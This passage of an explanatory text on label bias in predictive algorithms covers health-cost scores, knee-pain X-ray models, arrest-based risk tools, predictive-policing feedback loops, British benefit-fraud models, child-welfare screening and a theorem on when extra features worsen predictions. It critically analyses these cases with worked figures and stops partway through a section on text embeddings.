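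Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could in principle have corrected for errors in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors offset a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band would have given 26.9 percent, and filling every place that way regardless of cost scores would have given 29.2 percent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

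### What the developer changed

The original evidence came from a single hospital, and the researchers had no contact with the algorithm's manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. When they shared their results, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, so the disparity was not limited to that hospital.

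The company and the researchers then worked together to replace future cost as the label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, keeping the same patients, features and training process. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes the health part as the number of active chronic conditions that patients would need to manage. The excess among Black patients fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

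The team took this as evidence that label bias can be fixed without new statistical methods. It is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap. But the index included chronic conditions, which the test also counted, so some improvement was to be expected. We can't tell from this result how much fairer the new scores were by other measures of need. The result also came from an experiment. The researchers wrote that they hoped to include improved labels in a future version of the product, and warned that other developers might not respond the same way.

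Using cost as the label was normal practice in 2019. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

More recent evidence on the use of cost labels is limited. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a paper on professionals' experiences of AI bias, states that developers often approximate patients' needs by cost, readmissions or the frequency of hospital stays. The review *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* likewise reports that researchers often measure health by spending or use of services, because real health is difficult to measure. These general remarks suggest that the practice continued after the publicity around the 2019 study, but neither paper counts the products in use, so how common it still is remains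 unclear.

### Conditions, need and benefit

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Conditions can go unrecorded when a patient rarely sees a doctor, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the true gap in health at a given score may be wider than the study found. A count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The laboratory results partly address both problems because they measure severity and do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

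Obermeyer and colleagues describe health as having many dimensions and no single precise measure. They treat choosing a label as weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each option, and they don't present the count as the correct one.

Even a perfect measure of need would not settle who should get a place, because the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most. Suppose the programme would cut one patient's chance of going into hospital from 60 percent to 55 percent, and another's from 30 percent to 10 percent. The first patient has the greater need, but the second would benefit four times as much. Predicting benefit therefore requires a counterfactual target, which the records don't contain. The health systems avoided this difficulty by assuming that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most. The study adopts that assumption without testing it.

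These programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system whose main aim is to save money therefore has reason to use avoidable cost as the label instead of total cost, because much of the total is not the kind of cost the programmes reduce.

But avoidable cost has its own distortions. Poor access to ordinary care may lower a patient's total spending yet lead to more emergencies. Black patients in the sample made 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for white patients. With a label based on emergencies, poor access could therefore look like greater need, whereas with total cost it looks like better health. To find out who benefits from the programme, a health system would have to compare similar patients inside and outside it, ideally after assigning some places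 at random.

The study's records are confidential, so the team released a synthetic version. Other researchers have since used it to ask whether a model with fewer features would select patients in greater need.

### Learning from patients' pain

The chronic-condition label still relied on doctors' records. Mullainathan's *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* pairs the cost algorithm with a 2021 study of knee pain that used patients' own reports instead. Mullainathan and Obermeyer both worked on the knee study.

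Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints wear down, report more knee pain than other patients. Radiologists usually judge the severity of the disease from an X-ray, using a five-point scale called the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Earlier studies had found that the difference in pain remained large among patients with the same grade. The extra pain might have come from outside the knee, for example from stress or social isolation, or from something inside the knee that the grade missed. Kellgren and Lawrence had developed the scale decades earlier by studying white British populations.

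These explanations call for different treatments, so the researchers looked for a way to tell them apart. They used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The participants had also answered a questionnaire that scored the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and other markings, to steer it towards medically relevant features, but they chose the final model by how well it predicted pain.

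They tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients whom the network had not seen. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The team then used a regression to estimate the gap between patients whose knees scored the same on a given measure of severity. With the radiologists' grade as the measure, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9 percent of the original gap. With the network's prediction, the gap shrank to 6.1 points, so the prediction explained 43 percent. The margins of error were wide, at 3 to 16 percent for the grade and 33 to 56 percent for the network, but they did not overlap.

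The network also explained more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32 percent versus 16 percent) and between patients with and without a college degree (30 percent versus 8 percent).

The network's predictions still tracked pain after the researchers controlled for race and social background, and within each group the network predicted pain better than the grade did. This is evidence against the possibility that it had simply learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients, which would shrink the gap without measuring anything about the knees. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times as much.

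The X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grade left out, and these signs were more common in Black patients' knees. Training a network to reproduce the grade from the same X-rays would not have pushed it to detect them. The choice of measure could affect treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. Under a rule requiring both severe pain and severe disease, replacing the grade with the network's measure raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a knee replacement from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decided or whether the additional patients would have done well.

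Reported pain is an imperfect label for knee damage because it also varies with mood, stress and many other things that X-rays can't show. The network explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the researchers couldn't identify which knee features it was using. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and it could come from outside the knee or from damage that X-rays don't capture.

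## Can arrests and investigations stand for crime, fraud and neglect?

Medical spending depends partly on who seeks care. Records of crime, benefit fraud and child neglect depend even more on where officials look, since few people report themselves. An event enters these records only after somebody notices it and an official acts. If we ignore false accusations for a moment, the probabilities multiply as they did for strokes:

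P(recorded offence) = P(offence) × P(someone notices, given an offence) × P(official action, given that someone notices)

Arrest and investigation labels reflect both people's conduct and how officials enforce the rules. A model trained on them gives high scores to people who offend often, but also to people whom officials watch closely. Officials often use past records to decide where to look next, so errors in those records can lead to further errors. Some accusations are also false, and a wrongful arrest goes on file as an offence.

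### Arrests for violent crime

Many American courts use risk assessment tools such as COMPAS when they decide on bail, sentences or parole. These tools count a new arrest as a new offence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Critics of the report replied that the scores were calibrated for re-arrest across the two groups. Much of the later research used re-arrest as the measure of reoffending, so it could not establish whether the scores were fair as predictions of offending.

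Police go looking for drug and traffic offences, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for them. Evaluators have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. The racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime also roughly matches victims' descriptions of their attackers in surveys.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined whether this trust is justified, using incident reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept about 3.5 million violent incidents with a single victim and a single offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often an arrest followed.

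| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

The gap is the reverse of the one for drug offences, so a model trained on arrests of every kind could overstate Black defendants' drug offending and understate their violent offending. No single correction for race would fix both errors.

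Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from geography. In Tennessee, the gap was 20 percentage points. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

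Smaller gaps often remained within a single police agency. Fogliato and colleagues tried to explain them with a regression that included the weapon, the injury, the time of day and whether the victim knew the offender. The estimated effect of the offender's race varied with the set of incidents analyzed, and sometimes changed sign. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. They conclude that such a regression cannot support causal claims about race, and that earlier studies that reported a single estimate of its effect may have misled readers.

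The low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, where most of those offenders' victims are also Black, have two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, and people with good reason to distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't separate these explanations because they contain almost no information about who cooperated. Differences in record-keeping could also affect the rates, since an agency that doesn't file incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime.

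The differences between places matter for a risk tool whatever their cause. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40 percent chance of committing one simple assault after their release, and the police hear of any assault that happens. The chance of a re-arrest is about 10 percent in Memphis (0.40 × 0.26) and about 22 percent in Nashville (0.40 × 0.54). A tool that fits the arrest records perfectly, and whose features reveal the city, will rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. The type of crime has a similar effect. About a quarter of the rapes in the data led to an arrest, compared with roughly half of the aggravated assaults, so a tool trained on arrests is likely to underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders. The number of previous arrests, a common feature in such tools, has the same distortions as the label.

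The study covers only incidents that police knew about. A national survey found that victims reported about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019, so the true share of offences that end in arrest is lower than the table suggests. The 16 states don't represent the country, and the data mostly record Hispanic people as white. The findings still show that arrests are an uneven sample of violent offences, even for the crimes where researchers had trusted them most. They don't provide a way to correct risk tools for this, because a risk tool predicts what one person will do over several years and the FBI data have no identifiers for following an offender from one incident to the next.

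### When the records direct the patrols

Police departments also use predictions to decide where to send officers. PredPol, one of the best-known products for this, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It starts with a constant background rate of crime for each area, then raises the predicted rate for each crime recorded nearby, by an amount that shrinks over time. The software receives no information about race, and The Markup (2021) quotes the company's argument that this removes the possibility of civil rights violations. But location can carry much of the same information, and which crimes are recorded depends on where officers were.

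In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the algorithm published by PredPol's makers to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the researchers assumed that officers would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it repeatedly selected the same places, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

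This was a simulation, and The Markup points out that it used no predictions PredPol had made for a police department. One could also object that drug users don't necessarily buy or carry drugs near their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the incidents in the Oakland data involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback doesn't depend on these estimates, because even if the first records were representative, using them to direct patrols would make later ones unrepresentative.

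*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows why with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and each ball represents a crime on file in one of them. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols that ball's neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball for that neighbourhood to the urn.

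Suppose the neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but the old records give A two balls and B only one. To keep the arithmetic short, let the officer find a crime on every patrol. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of patrolling A | Patrol goes to | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | 3 and 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A | 4 and 1 |
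| 3 | 4 and 1 | 80% | B | 4 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 67% | A | 5 and 2 |

In this run, the chance of patrolling A is 71 percent by the fifth morning. Averaged over all possible runs, A's share stays at two-thirds indefinitely, because that was its share of the old records. In any one run, it settles at a value that depends heavily on the first few draws. It has no tendency to move towards one-half, even though the neighbourhoods are identical.

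If the crime rates differ at all, the long-run result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually receive all the patrols, although a fair division would give it 52 percent.

The shift toward B can take a very long time, however, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. Starting from 100 balls each, with one patrol a day, the average path of this model takes more than 7,000 years to give B even two-thirds of the patrols. The shift is much faster when the crime rates are further apart or the software discards old incidents, as PredPol does. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day and used estimated rates of drug use for the two Oakland districts with the most incidents on file. Over 1,000 simulated days,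 the urn ended up sending every patrol to one district, whose fair share was 56.7 percent.

Their correction is to throw away some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the crime goes on file only if that ball stands for the other neighbourhood. With two balls for A and one for B, and crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are:

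| | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ball for A | 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.067 | 2/3 × 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.022 |
| Ball for B | 1/3 × 0.11 = 0.037 | 1/3 × 0.11 × 2/3 = 0.024 |

Without the correction, A gains balls almost twice as fast as B, even though it has less crime. With it, the ratio of A's rate to B's is 10 to 11, regardless of how many balls the urn contains. Random discarding serves the same purpose here as weighting does in the bail cases, where rare types of defendant are counted more than once. A police department could apply the method without access to the software's inner workings, by filtering the incidents it feeds in. In year-long simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right division.

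The correction adjusts only for how often officers visit a place. It works only if a visit to either neighbourhood turns up the same share of the crime there. Suppose the two have equal crime, but officers in A stop and search people while officers in B stay in their cars and find half as much. In the long run, the corrected urn will then send two-thirds of the patrols to A.

### Reports from victims

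Departments can also rely on crimes that residents report. A call to the police doesn't require a patrol to be nearby, so these records should be much less exposed to the loop. The urn model supports this argument to a large extent. Suppose discovered and reported crimes count equally, residents report crime at its true rate, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the crime rates. The long-run share of patrols for A, called *x*, then has to satisfy

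*x* = (*c*<sub>A</sub>*x* + *c*<sub>A</sub>) / (*c*<sub>A</sub>*x* + *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *x*) + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

The terms containing *x* come from patrols and the others from reports. The two Oakland districts have rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, which gives an *x* of about 60 percent. In the urn model, this leaves a small error of about 3 percentage points above the fair share, whereas patrol discoveries alone led to an error of 43 points. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the feedback without removing it, and their simulation of PredPol still seemed prone to it when the data included many reported incidents.

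The result depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere. Drug possession usually has no victim to call the police, so there would be few reports of the offences in the Oakland study. Victims of violence often don't call either, and Fogliato and colleagues note that reporting rates vary considerably by type of crime. A department that used only residents' reports would largely avoid the feedback loop, but it would be predicting who calls the police. If it trained its model on arrests that followed those calls, the difference between Memphis and Nashville would return.

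### Fraud and error in British benefits

Benefit fraud requires intent, which an agency can seldom observe, while a wrong payment shows up in its accounts. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) as an example of an agency that used wrong payments as a proxy for fraud. According to the paper, the label was whether a claim contained any inaccuracy, so it counted honest mistakes as well as fraud. But the two newspaper reports the paper cites are about different models, and DWP's own documents suggest that this description fits only one of them.

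Local councils pay housing benefit to help people with their rent. DWP's *Appendix A* (2021), a set of answers to councils' questions, explains that the housing benefit model scores every claim by the probability of a change in entitlement. DWP marks the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country for a full review, in which the council checks all the claimant's details. The reviews are meant to find changes that claimants have not reported, but entitlement also changes when somebody reports a pay rise as required or moves out.

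The model gives high scores to tenants in supported accommodation, for example, because their claims are two to three times as likely as others to end and their awards are high. Councils complained that these tenants made up a large proportion of the cases they had to review, and DWP let them use their discretion. The review outcomes don't isolate fraud either. If a claimant doesn't answer the council's letters and the council stops the benefit, it may count this as a successful review and record a decrease, so the same code can cover fraud, error, ordinary changes and unanswered letters.

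Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that two out of three high-risk claims in the pilot involved the wrong amount of benefit. The campaign group obtained figures for the next three years, and The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that two-thirds of the claims flagged in that period were legitimate. The remaining third were wrong awards, so the share that involved fraud must have been smaller unless every error was deliberate.

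### The model for benefit advances

DWP's other model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills before their first regular payment. A member of staff reviews the requests that the model marks as high-risk before DWP pays any money.

According to a DWP data protection assessment, the department trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be advances fraud or not. This label is closer to the property of interest than a change in entitlement, because investigators are supposed to distinguish fraud from error. But it is still a judgement, and it exists only for claims that reached an investigator, which makes it another case of selective labels. Outsiders can't check how those claims were chosen. In the official public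 record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP mentions only "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the description of the training data. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection and found that DWP had fully answered seven.

The department uses a similar judgement to evaluate the model. DWP's *UC Advances Model* (2025), which assesses fairness for the year to March 2025, counts a referral as correct if the member of staff refused to pay. The table shows how likely each group was to be referred, and how likely its referrals were to end in refusal, relative to a comparison group.

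| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
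| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The group aged 66 and over made up only 0.1 percent of the data, so its figures are unreliable. The pattern is clearer for people aged 45 to 65. The model referred them more often, and staff more often found nothing that justified a refusal. DWP took this as a sign that the model was working less well than it should, and said it would retrain it.

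DWP's rule for reading these figures is questionable, though. It regards a result as good when both numbers are above one or both are below one. By that rule, couples pass. But a referred couple was only about a quarter as likely to face refusal as a referred single claimant, so the model wasted far more of its referrals on couples. The rule also counts the result for non-UK nationals as inconsistent, although their referrals ended in refusal about as often as those of UK nationals. If the scores meant the same thing for every group, we would expect roughly equal refusal rates among referrals, along with different referral rates wherever the groups differed in risk. (Refusal rates could still differ somewhat, because one group's scores may lie further above the cut-off.)

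The near-equal rate for non-UK nationals is reassuring only if staff did not refuse honest foreign claimants more readily than honest UK ones. If they did, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to verify, the refusals would make unjustified referrals look correct. The figures contain no independent finding of fraud that could rule this out. Even a higher rate of fraudulent requests in a group would not mean that its members commit more fraud. As DWP points out, fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a request in a pensioner's name may come from someone else.

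DWP's design is better in one respect than that of most agencies that rely on enforcement records, because it also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk. This provides outcomes for requests that the model did not flag. The staff don't see the scores or know which requests the model referred, so they have less reason to expect fraud in a particular case. Using a control sample drawn from both high-risk and low-risk requests, DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. The assessment says that the sample combines the two kinds "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, the ratio could not exceed two, so DWP presumably sampled both kinds at the same rate.

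A ratio of refusals still doesn't measure how much fraud there is. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. It infers the amount from wider statistics, which put advances fraud at between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25 (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Over three years the model directly saved less than £5 million, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP says the model also contributed to a fall of more than half in estimated advances fraud. But the department introduced other controls over the same period and widened its definition of advances fraud, so these estimates can't isolate the model's contribution.

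In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted one machine learning model in use at DWP that October and four more in development and testing. Currie and Spring found pilots of models for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing costs and undeclared savings. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained disparities. DWP says the safeguards are sufficient because a person makes every decision and a legitimate request that the model refers typically takes one extra day. That is the delay when the staff member recognises that the referral was a mistake. It doesn't cover an honest claimant whom both the model and the staff member misjudge, and whose case is then recorded in the statistics as a success.

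*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, using a system that treated dual nationality and low income as signs of fraud. If an agency had trained a new model on those accusations before they were overturned, the model would also have learned to associate dual nationality and low income with fraud.

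### Removal from home as a label for neglect

Child-welfare agencies have even less direct evidence than benefit offices, because neglect happens in private and young children can't report it. The Allegheny County model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Before that can happen, somebody has to report the family, staff have to send the report for investigation, and investigators have to find grounds for removal.

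An invented example shows how contact with public services could affect the predictions. Two groups of 1,000 families each include 50 with severe neglect. The first group relies on public clinics and benefit offices, whose staff report 40 of the 50. The second group pays for private help, and the agency learns of only 20 of the 50. If half of the reported cases end in removal, the records will contain 20 removals in the first group and 10 in the second. A model whose features indicate who uses public services will then predict twice the risk of removal for the first group. Coston describes the concern about such tools similarly, asking whether they simply flag families who have more dealings with social services.

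The Allegheny model can also influence its own future labels. Suppose two reports describe children in equal danger, but the model scores one family higher. Staff investigate 80 percent of reports with the higher score and 40 percent of those with the lower one, and half of the investigations in each group lead to removal. The removal rates will be 40 and 20 percent, which will seem to confirm the earlier scores when the model is retrained on these cases. This loop is weaker than the one in the urn if families that staff pass over can be reported again, but stronger if families under investigation attract further reports because more professionals are watching them.

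Coston cites reports by the Associated Press that Oregon was dropping its screening tool in 2022 and that the US Justice Department was examining Allegheny's in 2023. Neither event is evidence about how well removal tracks maltreatment. To investigate that, researchers need outcomes that the agency doesn't produce itself, such as hospital records of children's injuries. A child with a broken arm usually gets to a hospital whether or not a call screener took an earlier report seriously. Hospital records would miss most neglect, which seldom leaves an injury that a doctor can code. But if children with high scores had more injuries than other children with the same level of contact with public services, it would be hard to explain the difference by surveillance alone.

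## Why can more data make predictions of the real property worse?

People who build predictive models often give them all the available information, because a useful feature should improve the predictions and training should give a useless one little weight. Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School described this "kitchen sink" approach to the research institute Stanford HAI. Under this approach, sunspots or the price of coffee belong in the model if they help to predict reoffending.

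The reasoning is sound when the aim is to predict the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that it can fail when the aim is to predict the property the label stands for.

### Two people with the same arrest record

Suppose two people have equally long arrest records, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. If people in both areas offend equally often on average, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record where there are more police. That person will probably commit fewer in future too, but the police are still more likely to arrest them again.

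An example with invented figures shows how both can be true. Suppose people in each area commit six offences on average over a few years, and a person's future offending tends to be halfway between their past level and that average.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests on file | 2 | 2 |
| Share of offences that lead to an arrest | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Likely number of past offences | 4 | 10 |
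| Expected future offences | 5 | 8 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that receives only the arrest record gives these two people the same score. If it also receives the area, it gives the person in the heavily policed area a higher score. This makes its predictions of arrests more accurate, but it ranks the two people in the wrong order for offending.

Statisticians call the arrest record a *collider* because it has two causes, offending and policing. These may be unrelated in the whole population, but among people with the same record, those who live with more policing have typically offended less.

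Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also built a simulation in which every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person's arrests in each of two periods equal 0.4 times the level of policing in their neighbourhood, plus 0.4 times their offending, plus chance. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending, the correlation between a person's offending in the two periods is 0.4. The formulas in the paper's supplement then give these average squared errors:

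| Features used to predict later arrests | Error for later arrests | Error for later offending |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and policing | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the level of policing to the model improves its predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of offending worse than giving everyone the same score. Rescaling the predictions would not fix this, because their correlation with later offending falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

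### The theorem

As before, let *P* be the property, *L* the label and *X* the features already in the model. Let *Z* be a feature that the builders might add. Write *f* for the average label among people with a given *X*, and *g* for the average label among people with a given *X* and *Z*. These are the best possible predictions of *L* without and with the extra feature. The theorem compares their errors as predictions of *P*:

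E[(*g* − *P*)²] − E[(*f* − *P*)²] = E[Var(*L* | *X*)] − E[Var(*L* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*g*, *P* | *X*)]

E is an average over the population, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The bar means "among people with the same value of" whatever follows it.

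If the left side is positive, adding *Z* makes predictions of the property worse. The two variance terms on the right measure how much *Z* improves predictions of the label, and this amount is never negative. So if the covariance of *g* and *P* is zero or less among people with the same *X*, any improvement in predicting the label makes predictions of the property worse.

To prove this, we expand the squares in both errors and subtract the error of *f* from the error of *g*. E[*P*²] cancels, which leaves E[*g*²] − E[*f*²] − 2(E[*gP*] − E[*fP*]). Among people with the same *X*, the values of *g* average out to *f*. The two predictions therefore have the same mean, and E[*g*²] − E[*f*²] is the extra variance of *g*, which equals the variance in *L* that *Z* explains. For the same reason, E[*gP*] − E[*fP*] is the average covariance of *g* and *P* among people with the same *X*.

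A simpler condition applies when *Z* enters the prediction at a constant rate, so that *g* = *h*(*X*) + *cZ* for some function *h* and some number *c* other than zero. Leaving *Z* out then gives better predictions of the property if

E[Cov(*P*, *Z* | *X*)] = 0, or sign(E[Cov(*P*, *Z* | *X*)]) = −sign(E[Cov(*L*, *Z* | *X*)])

A feature makes predictions of the property worse if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the label but not to the property, or is related to the two in opposite directions. The employment gaps that lowered workers' reviews by a point are an example of the first case, if they have nothing to do with how well people work. Policing in the simulation is an example of the second. Among people with the same record, its covariance is 0.31 with later arrests and −0.06 with later offending.

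The sign condition is enough to justify dropping a feature, but a feature can do harm without meeting it. When *Z* enters at a constant rate, the right side of the theorem reduces to

*c* × (E[Cov(*L*, *Z* | *X*)] − 2E[Cov(*P*, *Z* | *X*)])

So a feature can be related to the property in the right direction and still increase the squared error, if its covariance with the property is less than half its covariance with the label. In the simulation, the sign condition stops holding when the effect of neighbourhood on offending reaches about 0.09. But leaving policing out still gives the smaller squared error until that effect reaches about 0.38, almost as large as the direct effect of policing on arrests. If only the ranking of people matters, including policing becomes the better choice earlier, at about 0.28.

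Extra features can make predictions of the property worse when the label's errors are systematic, but not when the label differs from the property only by independent noise. Suppose *L* = *P* + *S*, where *S* is an error unrelated to any of the features. The best prediction of *L* is then the best prediction of *P* plus a constant, so adding a feature never increases the prediction error, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved. Extra features are also harmless when clerks swap "stroke" and "no stroke" equally often for all patients, because these mistakes weaken each feature's relationship with the label but don't reverse it.

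### Real arrests and simulated offending

To see how this might affect a real risk tool, the researchers used real data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019, including the defendants' records and later re-arrests. One model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of previous arrests. A second model also used whether the arrest had happened in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

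Nobody knew which defendants had gone on to offend, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They gave each person a probability of offending based on age, previous arrests and whether the arrest was in a high-policing area, and they varied the effect of the area, *ρ*, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Under their formula, a 30-year-old with two previous arrests has a 43 percent chance of offending if arrested outside a high-policing area. If arrested inside one, the same person has a 21 percent chance when *ρ* is −1 and a 67 percent chance when *ρ* is 1.

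The model without location had a higher AUC for simulated offending than the model with location when *ρ* was negative, but a lower AUC when *ρ* was sufficiently positive.

These results show what follows from each assumption about *ρ*, but not which assumption is true. A police district may have many arrests because it has many officers, a lot of crime, or both. The simulation's weights for age and previous arrests also came from a model of re-arrest. Using them assumes that previous arrests predict offending about as well as they predict re-arrest, and label bias is a reason to doubt that.

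Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movement and found that police ticketed drivers at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how much people sped. The direction of the bias can also vary. Police in Memphis made arrests for a smaller share of simple assaults than police around Nashville, so two assault arrests in Memphis probably reflect more violence than two around Nashville.

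### Fewer features and sicker patients

For their other case study, the researchers returned to the algorithm that used health-care cost as a stand-in for need. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features covering patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 features that described current health.

They then counted how many of the highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places. Using past costs shifts places to patients who are expensive for reasons other than illness.

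Here the researchers did not have to invent the outcome by assuming how it depended on the features. But they used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released, in which the relationships between variables resemble those in the real records. The result should carry over to the original patients if the resemblance is close enough, but the researchers did not test this.

The comparison also removed 22 features at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping past costs, or whether dropping age and sex helped. Because the test counted recorded conditions, it may have favoured a model built entirely on recorded health.

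Removing information about race or access to care does not always improve predictions. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a model of colorectal cancer risk in which the quality of one feature, reported family history, varied by race. Adding race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. If a group's family histories are less complete, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for its members, and a model can allow for that only if group membership is an input. The remedy therefore depends on whether the systematic error is in the label or in the features.

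### How text embeddings pass on label bias

An analyst can delete a column that records the police district, but gender is much harder to remove from the text of a job or university application, because names, pronouns and many subtler cues reveal it. When Isley and colleagues altered master's applicants' scores to favour men, embeddings of the application materials revealed gender almost perfectly.

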